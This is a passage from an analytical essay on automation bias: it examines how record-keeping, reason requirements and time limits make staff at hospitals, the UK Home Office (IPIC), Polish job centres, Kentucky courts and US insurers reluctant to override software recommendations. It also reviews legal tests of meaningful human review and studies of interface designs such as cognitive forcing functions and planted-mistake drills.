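| Cancer patient not sent for a scan (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The difference between keeping and deleting the AI results was statistically significant for unnecessary scans but not for missed cancers. With five radiologists each reading eight X-rays, the significant difference amounts to about two of 40 decisions. The wrong advice had a much larger effect, even when the radiologists believed it would be deleted. In the last session, the AI results were again kept, but a box marked each suspicious area. Missed cancers fell to 20.7%, although by then the radiologists had seen the X-rays three times.

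Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its opinion is on file. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital, but the pilot was too small to establish that. If the effect is real, the record discouraged radiologists from overriding the AI when they should have.

Deleting the AI's results would remove that pressure, but the hospital would also lose the evidence it needs to see where the software goes wrong. It could instead keep the results in a separate database for quality checks, outside the patient's file. The pilot did not test this, and radiologists might not feel much safer if they thought a court could still obtain the results.

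## Government offices, courts and insurers where refusal needs an explanation

Officials who disagree with software also leave records that others can read, and the consequences usually fall on people outside the office. The UK Home Office's immigration tool requires caseworkers to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Few rejections could mean that the recommendations are good, that rejecting them takes too much effort, or that caseworkers don't check them closely. Similar tools in Poland, Kentucky and American health insurance raise the same problem, and the only comparison that goes far towards solving it comes from Kentucky.

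### Three answers on a caseworker's screen

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) searches immigration records for people whom enforcement staff might act against and recommends a next step. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the London campaign group Privacy International, describes how IPIC works, based on training manuals that the Home Office released with many redactions. The department piloted the tool in 2016 and began testing a live version in October 2018. IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude cases according to set conditions, and doesn't use machine learning.

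The rules differ by team. One set is for preparing people for removal from the UK, and another covers people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay after Brexit. Others help staff to trace people who have lost contact with the authorities, or to pick out cases to share with other public bodies.

A manager sets up a working group and assigns caseworkers to it. In the group that prepares removals, each case has several tabs, including personal details, documents, barriers to removal, family and vulnerability. The manual also tells caseworkers to check the Home Office's main case databases. They then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

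The Home Office told the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that accepting a recommendation triggers nothing until staff also enter the action in the main casework system (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). The table combines this with the manuals' instructions for removal cases.

| | Accept | Reject | Put on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Chosen from a list, with an optional comment | Chosen from a list |
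| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that the tool does not recommend the person again | Come back and decide |
| Time to change the answer | 5 days | 20 days | Until the caseworker decides |

The Home Office redacted every reason on the rejection list except "reason not listed". A caseworker who picks that one can leave the comment box empty, and so can reject a recommendation without typing anything. This requirement is much lighter than that of the antibiotic prompt, which put a note in the patient's record if the doctor wrote nothing. But accepting is still the only one of the three answers that needs no reason, because a caseworker who wants to ask a manager must also pick one.

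The 5-day and 20-day limits also apply to the rules for digital reporting, reporting centres and tracing people. Under the EU Settlement Scheme rules, however, both acceptances and rejections take effect when the next weekly batch of cases arrives.

### How much harder it is to reject

Privacy International calls the unequal time limits and the requirement to give reasons only for rejections "design nudges" that encourage rubber-stamping. The manuals clearly show this asymmetry, but the difference in effort is harder to judge, and nobody has published timings for accepting or rejecting. A user who rejects a recommendation chooses from a menu and updates other systems, while one who accepts makes an entry in the casework system. Under the digital reporting rules, a user who accepts must then set the person up for digital reporting, which could easily take longer than rejecting.

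Accepting and rejecting a recommendation also differ in how much they expose staff to criticism. Managers can produce reports on everything staff do in IPIC, and a search shows whether a person's earlier recommendations were accepted or rejected. Both outcomes are recorded, so the reports alone don't single out staff who reject recommendations. A caseworker might still worry more about rejecting, because only a rejection comes with a reason that somebody can disagree with.

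Even a small gap could matter, since a caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation to prepare someone's removal bears little of the harm.

Caseworkers have a fortnight longer to reverse a rejection in IPIC than to reverse an acceptance. If a caseworker accepts one recommendation and rejects another on the first of the month, then learns on the eleventh that both answers were wrong, she can still change the rejection to an acceptance there, but not the acceptance to a rejection. Over many cases, this difference should raise the share of recommendations that end up accepted, even though it doesn't make rejecting any slower. The reason may be innocent, since an accepted case has to move on to the next team while a rejected one can wait. Under the manual's guidance for digital reporting, though, staff should change an acceptance only if they made a mistake, and there is no guidance on when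 to reverse a rejection.

The Home Office maintains that its staff make the decisions. It told the ICO that it encourages them to reject any recommendation they consider inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. A target for acceptances would discourage rejections far more than the reasons menu does. But a target for the number of cases cleared could have a similar effect, as in the earlier example of the caseworker with 420 minutes and 65 cases. The Home Office's statement doesn't cover targets for cases cleared, and Privacy International points out that the department is trying to clear backlogs.

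In November 2024, the ICO accepted the Home Office's account when deciding whether the department could withhold parts of its documents under freedom of information law. It did not examine whether caseworkers' reviews satisfied data-protection law. The Home Office also told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International says the Home Office acknowledges, in its own data-protection assessment, profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects on people.

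### What the pilot evaluation can and can't settle

The best public clue to how caseworkers behaved is the summary of the Home Office's evaluation of the pilot. Privacy International quotes the summary as reporting an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. The evaluation also found that users picked the "not listed" reason disproportionately often, and recommended changing the list of reasons.

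A higher acceptance rate could mean that IPIC selects cases better than the old system did. Suppose the old system sent caseworkers 100 cases, of which 60 were suitable for action, and they accepted those 60. If IPIC sends them 100 cases of which 75 are suitable, and they accept those 75, the rate has risen because selection improved. The rate would also be 75% if only 60 of IPIC's cases were suitable and caseworkers accepted 75, but then at least 15 people would face enforcement action that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

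The overuse of "not listed" is also ambiguous. Caseworkers may have had objections that the list didn't include, or they may have picked the quickest option, as many doctors do when closing an alert. The Home Office says it collects reasons to find faults in the rules and the data, so if caseworkers did have other objections, it lost that information. Privacy International treats the finding as a sign that the department knew about unexplained decisions, but the finding concerns rejections, and caseworkers never had to explain acceptances.

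The Home Office could test how its design affects caseworkers' answers, because managers already sort caseworkers into groups. It could randomly assign some groups to reject IPIC's recommendations without giving a reason, and others to give a reason whether they accept or reject. If caseworkers rejected more recommendations when they no longer had to give a reason, the requirement had been deterring some rejections. To learn whether those rejections were sound, experienced staff would have to review a random sample of cases with accepted and rejected recommendations, without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's answer.

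The manuals describe weaker checks than this. Officials look at a selection of the cases shared with other public bodies and can overturn decisions. For digital reporting, they review reports on recommendations that have already taken effect.

### A review that could not recommend removing the tag

Privacy International's complaint covers another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helped caseworkers review the GPS tracking of people on immigration bail. It calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear an ankle tag. It then recommended either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker that requires a fingerprint scan several times a day.

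Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office was using the tool in every case, it carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The tool never recommended ending tracking, so a caseworker who followed every recommendation would never have ended it. The 0.9% is therefore not an override rate, and it is not strong evidence of rubber-stamping. The number of caseworkers who chose the tracker when the tool recommended the tag, or the reverse, would be more informative, but the Home Office has not published it.

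The forms made it even harder to end the tracking. The software filled in standard text for keeping a person on a tag or moving them to a tracker, but had none for removing both. According to Privacy International, the standard text also stated that the tool had already considered whether the monitoring was proportionate. A caseworker who thought the monitoring was disproportionate would have had to contradict the form and find another way to record the decision.

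Quality checks also favoured the tag. If a caseworker decided to move someone to the handheld tracker, a checker could find the person unsuitable and send the case back for amendment. For decisions to keep the tag, the manual mentions only a report with feedback. This gave caseworkers who wanted to avoid having work returned a reason to choose the tag, whatever the tool recommended.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool saved effort. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter to a law firm in which the department mentions a recommendation from an automated support tool.

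### A complaint without a ruling

Privacy International's complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using both tools or, failing that, to make them comply with data-protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. A year after the filing, Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* still reported no ruling.

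A year's wait for a decision on the IPIC complaint is weak evidence about its merits. Privacy International had earlier raised concerns about GPS tagging. The ICO began discussing those concerns with the Home Office in August 2022 and issued an enforcement notice 19 months later, in March 2024 (ICO, 2024). At the same pace, a decision on IPIC would come in about March 2027.

It could take longer. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the regulator complained of "unprecedented" demand and too little money to meet it. Campaigners partly blamed the regulator's own choices. Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) announced a legal challenge and noted that the office had received nearly 40,000 data-protection complaints in a year and issued two fines. Meanwhile, IPIC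 seems to have continued. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists it among the tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations, but researchers in Poland obtained such a figure for a system that job centres used from 2014. A computer scored each unemployed person from registration details and interview answers, then placed them in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from employment, could get very little.

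Job-centre staff in Poland could change an unemployed person's profile. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz (2015) report in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that staff did so in 0.58% of cases.

Staff changed about 58 profiles per 10,000. If the system put even one person in 20 in the wrong profile, it would have made 500 mistakes per 10,000 people, and staff would have corrected at most 12% of them. They could have caught every mistake only if the system was right more than 99% of the time, which seems unlikely for a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's job prospects.

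Other explanations have more support. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, mentions three in *Automating Society* (2019): staff lacked time to think about the results, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed that the process was objective. Lack of time and fear of supervisors both discourage refusal. Staff who believe the process is objective have less reason to check its results, and making the profile easier to change would do little about that.

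Staff could also disagree without overriding the computer. They conducted the interview and recorded the answers, so someone who expected an unfair profile could choose a more favourable answer before the computer calculated anything. This would not be recorded as an override, so the 0.58% may understate how often staff departed from what the computer would have concluded on its own. If so, the system led staff to express some of their disagreement in a way that nobody could review.

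To separate these explanations, a job centre could have asked other counsellors to assess a random sample of people without seeing the profile. If they had often disagreed with the computer, that would have ruled out the explanation that it was nearly always right. In some offices, the centre could then have stopped telling supervisors when staff changed a profile, and checked whether staff there made more changes.

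Unemployed people could not formally appeal against their profiles, so nobody outside the job centre could force a review. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the use of personal data in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not depend on how rarely staff disagreed with the computer's profiles. The government abolished the profiles in 2019.

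### Judges who had to explain themselves in Kentucky

A Kentucky law placed a similar requirement on judges, who are much more independent. From June 2011, judges setting bail had to consider a score that estimated whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime before trial. If the score was low or moderate, the law presumed that the defendant would go free without putting up money. A judge could still demand money, but had to give a reason.

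In Kentucky, overriding the recommendation meant being harsher than it, so friction on overrides made release more likely. At the Home Office, friction on rejecting a recommendation instead makes enforcement more likely.

The presumption did not come to govern judges' decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases and found that the law considerably changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly increased the number of people released. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee that people will stop overriding a presumption, at least when they are judges who are used to explaining decisions and whom nobody can discipline for working slowly.

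More defendants also missed court or committed crimes before trial, so at least some of the cases in which judges had previously demanded money carried a real risk. This doesn't show that the extra releases were mistakes. Almost any increase in releases produces some failures, because people in jail can't miss court, and those failures have to be weighed against the benefit to the other defendants released.

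Before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of everything else that changed in 2011. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) separates them better by comparing defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high scores. The two groups posed nearly the same risk, but under the law only those below the line were recommended for release without money. Judges had already seen scores before the law, without a recommendation for either group, so Albright could compare how decisions changed on each side of the line.

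The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Released without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the line (recommendation after the law) | 27% | 42% | +15 points |
| Just above the line (no recommendation) | 25% | 28% | +3 points |

The three-point rise above the line reflects whatever else was happening in Kentucky's courts. Without a recommendation, the rate below the line would presumably also have risen three points, from 27% to 30%. It rose to 42%, so the recommendation added 12 points, a 40% increase over the expected 30%. Albright's actual estimate for defendants near the line was also about 40%.

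Comparing the groups only after the law would have mixed the effect of the recommendation with the effects of the small difference in risk and the word "high". Subtracting the earlier difference between the groups removes those two effects if they were as large before the law as after it. That assumption may not hold, because the law also required judges to consider the scores. If judges began taking the word "high" more seriously in 2011, some of the gap would come from that. The result is also weak evidence about defendants far from the line, whose cases judges may have found easier.

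Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the official tool recommended release. Conversely, the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model fears being wrong after ignoring a recommendation to jail. But the requirement to give a reason started on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants, since judges had to explain a departure only for defendants who had a presumption. The comparison therefore shows that the two together changed decisions, but not how much of the change came from requiring a reason.

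Judges may follow a recommendation to release someone because rejecting it requires an explanation, or because it protects them from blame if the release goes badly. A state could test this by making the same recommendation in every court and requiring reasons for rejecting it only in some, chosen at random. If judges released just as many people where they didn't have to give reasons, protection from blame would be the better explanation.

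Giving a reason did not make overrides even-handed. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A state's total number of overrides would not show this disparity. It appeared even among decisions by the same judge in the same period, so harsher judges working in counties with more Black defendants does not fully explain it.

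### When departing from the forecast breaks a target

Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, have used a tool called nH Predict to help decide how long to keep paying for care after a hospital stay. The tool, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation.

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue, without deciding whether the allegations about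 staff were true.

If they are true, the form on the screen hardly matters. A care coordinator might have 50 patients whose predicted stays average 20 days, or 1,000 days in total. If the target applied to all of them together, a 1% margin would leave ten spare days. One patient who needed another two weeks would exceed that margin unless somebody else went home early. Like the caseworker who could manage only seven refusals in a shift, the coordinator would have to ration departures from the recommendation among patients.

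The lawsuit's most quoted figure is about appeals by patients, not overrides by staff. It alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would be good evidence of mistakes, but the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while very sick patients may be less able to.

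KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found that patients in Medicare Advantage appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023 and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. These figures cover every insurer and kind of treatment, so they don't disprove the lawsuit's much lower appeal rate. They suggest that a high reversal rate is common and can't by itself be blamed on one tool.

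*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on UnitedHealth's documents. It reports that the company's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. The rise is consistent with staff finding it hard to depart from the software, but managers could also have tightened the criteria, or more people could have requested care they didn't need. In late 2022, the report found, the company also explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early or to concentrate on the denials least likely to be appealed or overturned.

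Better evidence would require the insurer's cooperation or a court order. Doctors who had not seen the prediction could review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. To test whether the target deterred staff, the insurer could drop it in some regions and keep it in others. In guidance from February 2024, the government's Medicare agency said that a plan can't end someone's care on the basis of a predicted length of stay alone, and must look at the patient's own condition. A plan could formally comply and still penalise staff who acted on the patient's condition instead of the prediction.

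### Legal tests of human review

Data-protection law deals mostly with whether a person took part in a decision, and much less with how hard it was for that person to disagree. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators' guidelines, which Privacy International quotes, apply the same "token gesture" test as the ICO's guidance. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

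An IPIC caseworker has the authority to reject a recommendation, and would still have it if rejecting took an hour. Article 22 therefore doesn't directly address the extra effort of rejecting a recommendation rather than accepting it. A court or regulator could treat that extra effort as evidence that the review was a token gesture, as Privacy International asks the ICO to do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic in a case about drivers dismissed for alleged fraud. According to Privacy International, the court based this on the information the reviewers examined, their qualifications and the drivers' inability to put their side, not on the effort it took a reviewer to disagree with the software.

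In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally decides whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When it gave an applicant a low score, the bank refused the loan almost every time.

This comes nearer to the problem, because people will tend to follow a tool's recommendations nearly always when refusing is much harder than accepting. But they will also tend to do so when the tool is very accurate and they review its recommendations carefully. Poland's profiles, which staff left alone more than 99% of the time, look much like SCHUFA's scores, while Kentucky's recommendations don't, although judges there had to justify every override. A test based on how often people follow the tool detects the effect of making refusal hard but doesn't measure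 how hard it is, and it can miss a design that suppresses only half of the good objections. British regulators and courts can take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, since it came after Brexit.

The UK has since changed its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the source of the "meaningful human involvement" test mentioned earlier. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, as long as people can challenge them and ask for human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. IPIC uses markers of illness and vulnerability, so it still matters whether its caseworkers are meaningfully involved.

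Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*, a law firm's note from early 2026, reports that the main data-protection changes had just taken effect and that the ICO was working on a statutory code for AI and automated decisions. The Act does not mention the effort it takes to disagree with a recommendation. The code could cover this, and ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Under either, an organisation could be asked to compare the steps for accepting a recommendation with the steps for rejecting it.

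Privacy International also makes an argument that applies whether or not a decision was solely automated. Data-protection law requires organisations to handle personal data fairly, and the group argues that IPIC discourages the fair scrutiny people would expect by setting time limits and requiring reasons only when officials reject a recommendation. This argument fits the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation better than Article 22 does, because a process can be unfair even if a person takes a real part in it. No regulator or court has yet ruled on the argument for IPIC.

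Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the interface. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must let those people override its output and help them stay aware of automation bias. A regulator could reasonably object that oversight isn't effective when accepting the output is instant and overriding it is slow. But the article doesn't limit how much slower overriding can be, and a provider could answer that its system complies because the override button works.

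This year's amendments postponed these EU rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as migration, public benefits and the courts. They don't apply to the Home Office. Even if they did, they might not cover IPIC, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. But caseworkers can feel as much pressure to accept a recommendation from such software as from a neural network.

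## Making acceptance take more effort

An organisation that fears its staff will approve whatever the software recommends can make recommendations slower to accept as well as quicker to refuse. Even experts sometimes follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

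In the lisinopril example, the software could hide the recommendation until the doctor has entered her own plan, delay it for half a minute, or show it only if she clicks for it. It could also lock the "accept" button until she types a reason or selects the blood-pressure readings that support the drug. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*, interruptions at the moment of decision that are meant to replace a quick habitual judgement with a considered one. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

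### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Most later work builds on an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but a quarter were wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

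Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version of this design also included a note when the AI was unsure. There were three forcing designs. The first made people choose before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Other participants had no AI. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient to remove.

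| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut reliance on wrong suggestions by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. People using the forcing designs therefore probably did about five points worse when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

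Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted the system they had used more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by a satisfaction survey could therefore end up with the version that lets the most mistakes through. They also report that people least liked the designs that worked best, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but were not significantly less willing to use them often.

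The three designs also differ in how much time and effort they require from a busy user. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 cases, and nothing makes the user spend that time thinking about the case. Some extra time does seem to help. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people given 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people given 10. Showing the recommendation on request takes almost no extra effort, but that effort goes into seeing the advice, not accepting it. Once the doctor has clicked to see it, accepting it is as easy as before, and if she never clicks, she misses the good advice too.

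Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longest, because the user has to work out every case, and it doesn't fully protect the user's judgement from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved them, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

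### Good advice lost along with bad

Experiments with language models show more clearly what happens to good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions on their own and then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for roughly half of the advice to be good and half bad. One task was to estimate how many objects, such as jellybeans, were in a picture. Some participants saw the model's full calculation and its answer. For others, the researchers deleted the last line, so participants had to finish the calculation to learn what the model recommended.

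Participants followed good advice 91% of the time with the full answer and 67% of the time with the last line missing. They resisted bad advice 15% of the time with the full answer and 43% of the time with the last line missing. Accuracy did not change significantly. The extra resistance depends on counting any movement towards the advice as following it. If only near-total adoption counts, participants resisted bad advice about equally often with both versions.

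Because half the advice was bad, the losses and gains roughly cancelled out. Most tools that organisations buy give better advice. If the advice were good in 90 of 100 cases where the user and the tool disagree, and people responded at the same rates, they would decide about 83 of the 100 correctly with the full answer and about 65 with the last line missing. If rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice are equally harmful, omitting the line improves decisions only when more than about 46% of the disputed advice is bad.

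A much lighter intervention worked better on the other task, which used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers added a sentence reminding people to verify the advice. Resistance to bad advice rose from 44% to 56%, and use of good advice did not fall. The reminder added little time, so its success does not fit well with the theory that people need to work harder. It did not have this effect on the estimates, though, and the researchers doubt that people would keep noticing it for long.

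How much time people have can reverse the result. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay recommending a decision. A chatbot that had the documents was available in the first third of the session, in the last third, throughout or never.

| Average essay score | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
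|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had to start alone scored half as much as those who had the chatbot's help at the start. With thirty minutes, they scored higher than those who had early help, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also did no better than people who never had the chatbot, except that their essays were less one-sided. A caseworker with six minutes for each file is closer to the ten-minute group.

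The order may matter less among doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians to give their diagnosis before or after seeing an AI's, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not significant. With ordinary reference materials, they averaged 75%. The written comparison may have partly served the same purpose as deciding first, by pointing out where the two opinions differed.

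### Questions about the evidence

A designer can also make the user answer a question before accepting. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a fourth just reviewed the work.

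Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. Participants who answered these questions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, which accepted the most. Before adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between either group and people who answered no questions. After the adjustment, people who answered questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly compared with people who answered none. Because the two analyses point in opposite directions, they are a poor basis for adding questions to an interface. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

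The questions in that experiment were about the AI's reasoning. A question about the case itself, such as which two readings show that the patient's blood pressure is high, would send the doctor back to the chart, and software could check her answer. It would help her less if the reason to refuse the AI's recommendation were elsewhere in the record, such as a bad reaction to the drug three years ago, because a question directs attention to what whoever wrote it thought of.

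### What people have to answer for

Linda Skitka, a psychologist, and Kathleen Mosier, who studied pilots for NASA, began testing accountability as a remedy in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the kind of task they used. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft while a computer aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. The aid's instructions contradicted the gauges six times, and students obeyed them an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never obeyed an instruction that contradicted the gauges. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for students without it.

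Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students they would have to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups obeyed fewer false instructions, and missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce, than students who didn't have to justify anything. Making students justify narrower parts of the job, such as how quickly they responded, did not bring the same improvement.

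These students were accountable for accuracy, whichever way they decided. An official who must explain herself only when rejecting a recommendation is accountable for disagreeing, and one whose manager counts closed cases is accountable for speed. Lerner and Tetlock's findings about audiences with a known preference would predict that these kinds of accountability have different effects.

The result may not carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to avoid errors. Perhaps an interview with a psychologist adds little for people who already feel responsible for their passengers.

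In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka's group found that two-person crews obeyed false instructions as often as people working alone. This casts some doubt on the EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, although the crews worked side by side and the EU rule requires each person to verify the match separately.

### Reasons for accepting, or for either answer

Requiring users to write a reason for accepting a recommendation reverses the usual rule, under which they must justify overriding one. Researchers do not seem to have run a trial of this requirement alone, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on evidence from similar designs. If a caseworker accepts 90 of 100 recommendations and refuses ten, and each reason takes 30 seconds to write, justifying the acceptances takes 45 minutes, compared with five minutes for the refusals.

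| Reasons required for | Time on acceptances | Time on refusals | Total | Cost gap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0 | 5 min | 5 min | +30 seconds |
| Acceptances only | 45 min | 0 | 45 min | −30 seconds |
| Both | 45 min | 5 min | 50 min | 0 |

Requiring reasons only for overrides takes the least time, which may be why this rule is common, but it favours the machine's recommendation. Once an organisation has decided to spend time on reasons for acceptance, requiring them for overrides too adds only five minutes and gives the caseworker no incentive to choose either answer.

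Requiring reasons only for acceptance can do as much damage as requiring them only for refusal. In the earlier example of a tool that makes 200 wrong recommendations in 1,000, a user made 112 mistakes when accepting and rejecting took equal effort. If accepting took more effort (an effort gap of −4), the same user would reject about 29 more of the wrong recommendations and 46 more of the right ones, for a total of 128 mistakes. The rule improves decisions only if users were already too trusting.

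However, using the same form for both answers doesn't make them take equal effort. The caseworker with the 65-case target needed four minutes more to refuse than to accept. If she had to fill in the same 30-second box for either answer, the gap would still be four minutes. A box for acceptances alone would cut it to three and a half. So an organisation that wants both answers to take about the same effort has to time the whole job, not just the form.

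Requiring people to give a reason for accepting a recommendation, as well as for overriding one, leaves a record of why they agreed, even if it doesn't make them think harder. If a reviewer later finds that a recommendation was wrong, she can see whether the caseworker missed a document or misjudged it, as long as the caseworker wrote something specific.

### Planted mistakes and random checks

An organisation can test a few decisions instead of slowing every one. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that investigators secretly insert mistakes into an AI's advice and see whether users report them. Users who miss a mistake get a warning first, and training later if necessary. Anthropic's planted command was this kind of test, although it was meant to measure the problem.

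Airports have long done something similar with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners become less inclined to report threats because real ones are so rare, and that screeners otherwise get hardly any feedback.

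The best recent evidence that planted cases improve detection comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which students searched for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. If this applies to advice, planting recommendations with wrong doses may help hospital staff spot wrong doses without helping them notice that a record belongs to another patient.

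Planted cases are also a slow way to judge individuals. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results per screener. If an office planted one mistake per 100 cases, a caseworker who handles 65 cases a shift would take about six weeks to see 20 of them. If she caught 14, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 86%, so a manager could not tell her apart from most of her colleagues.

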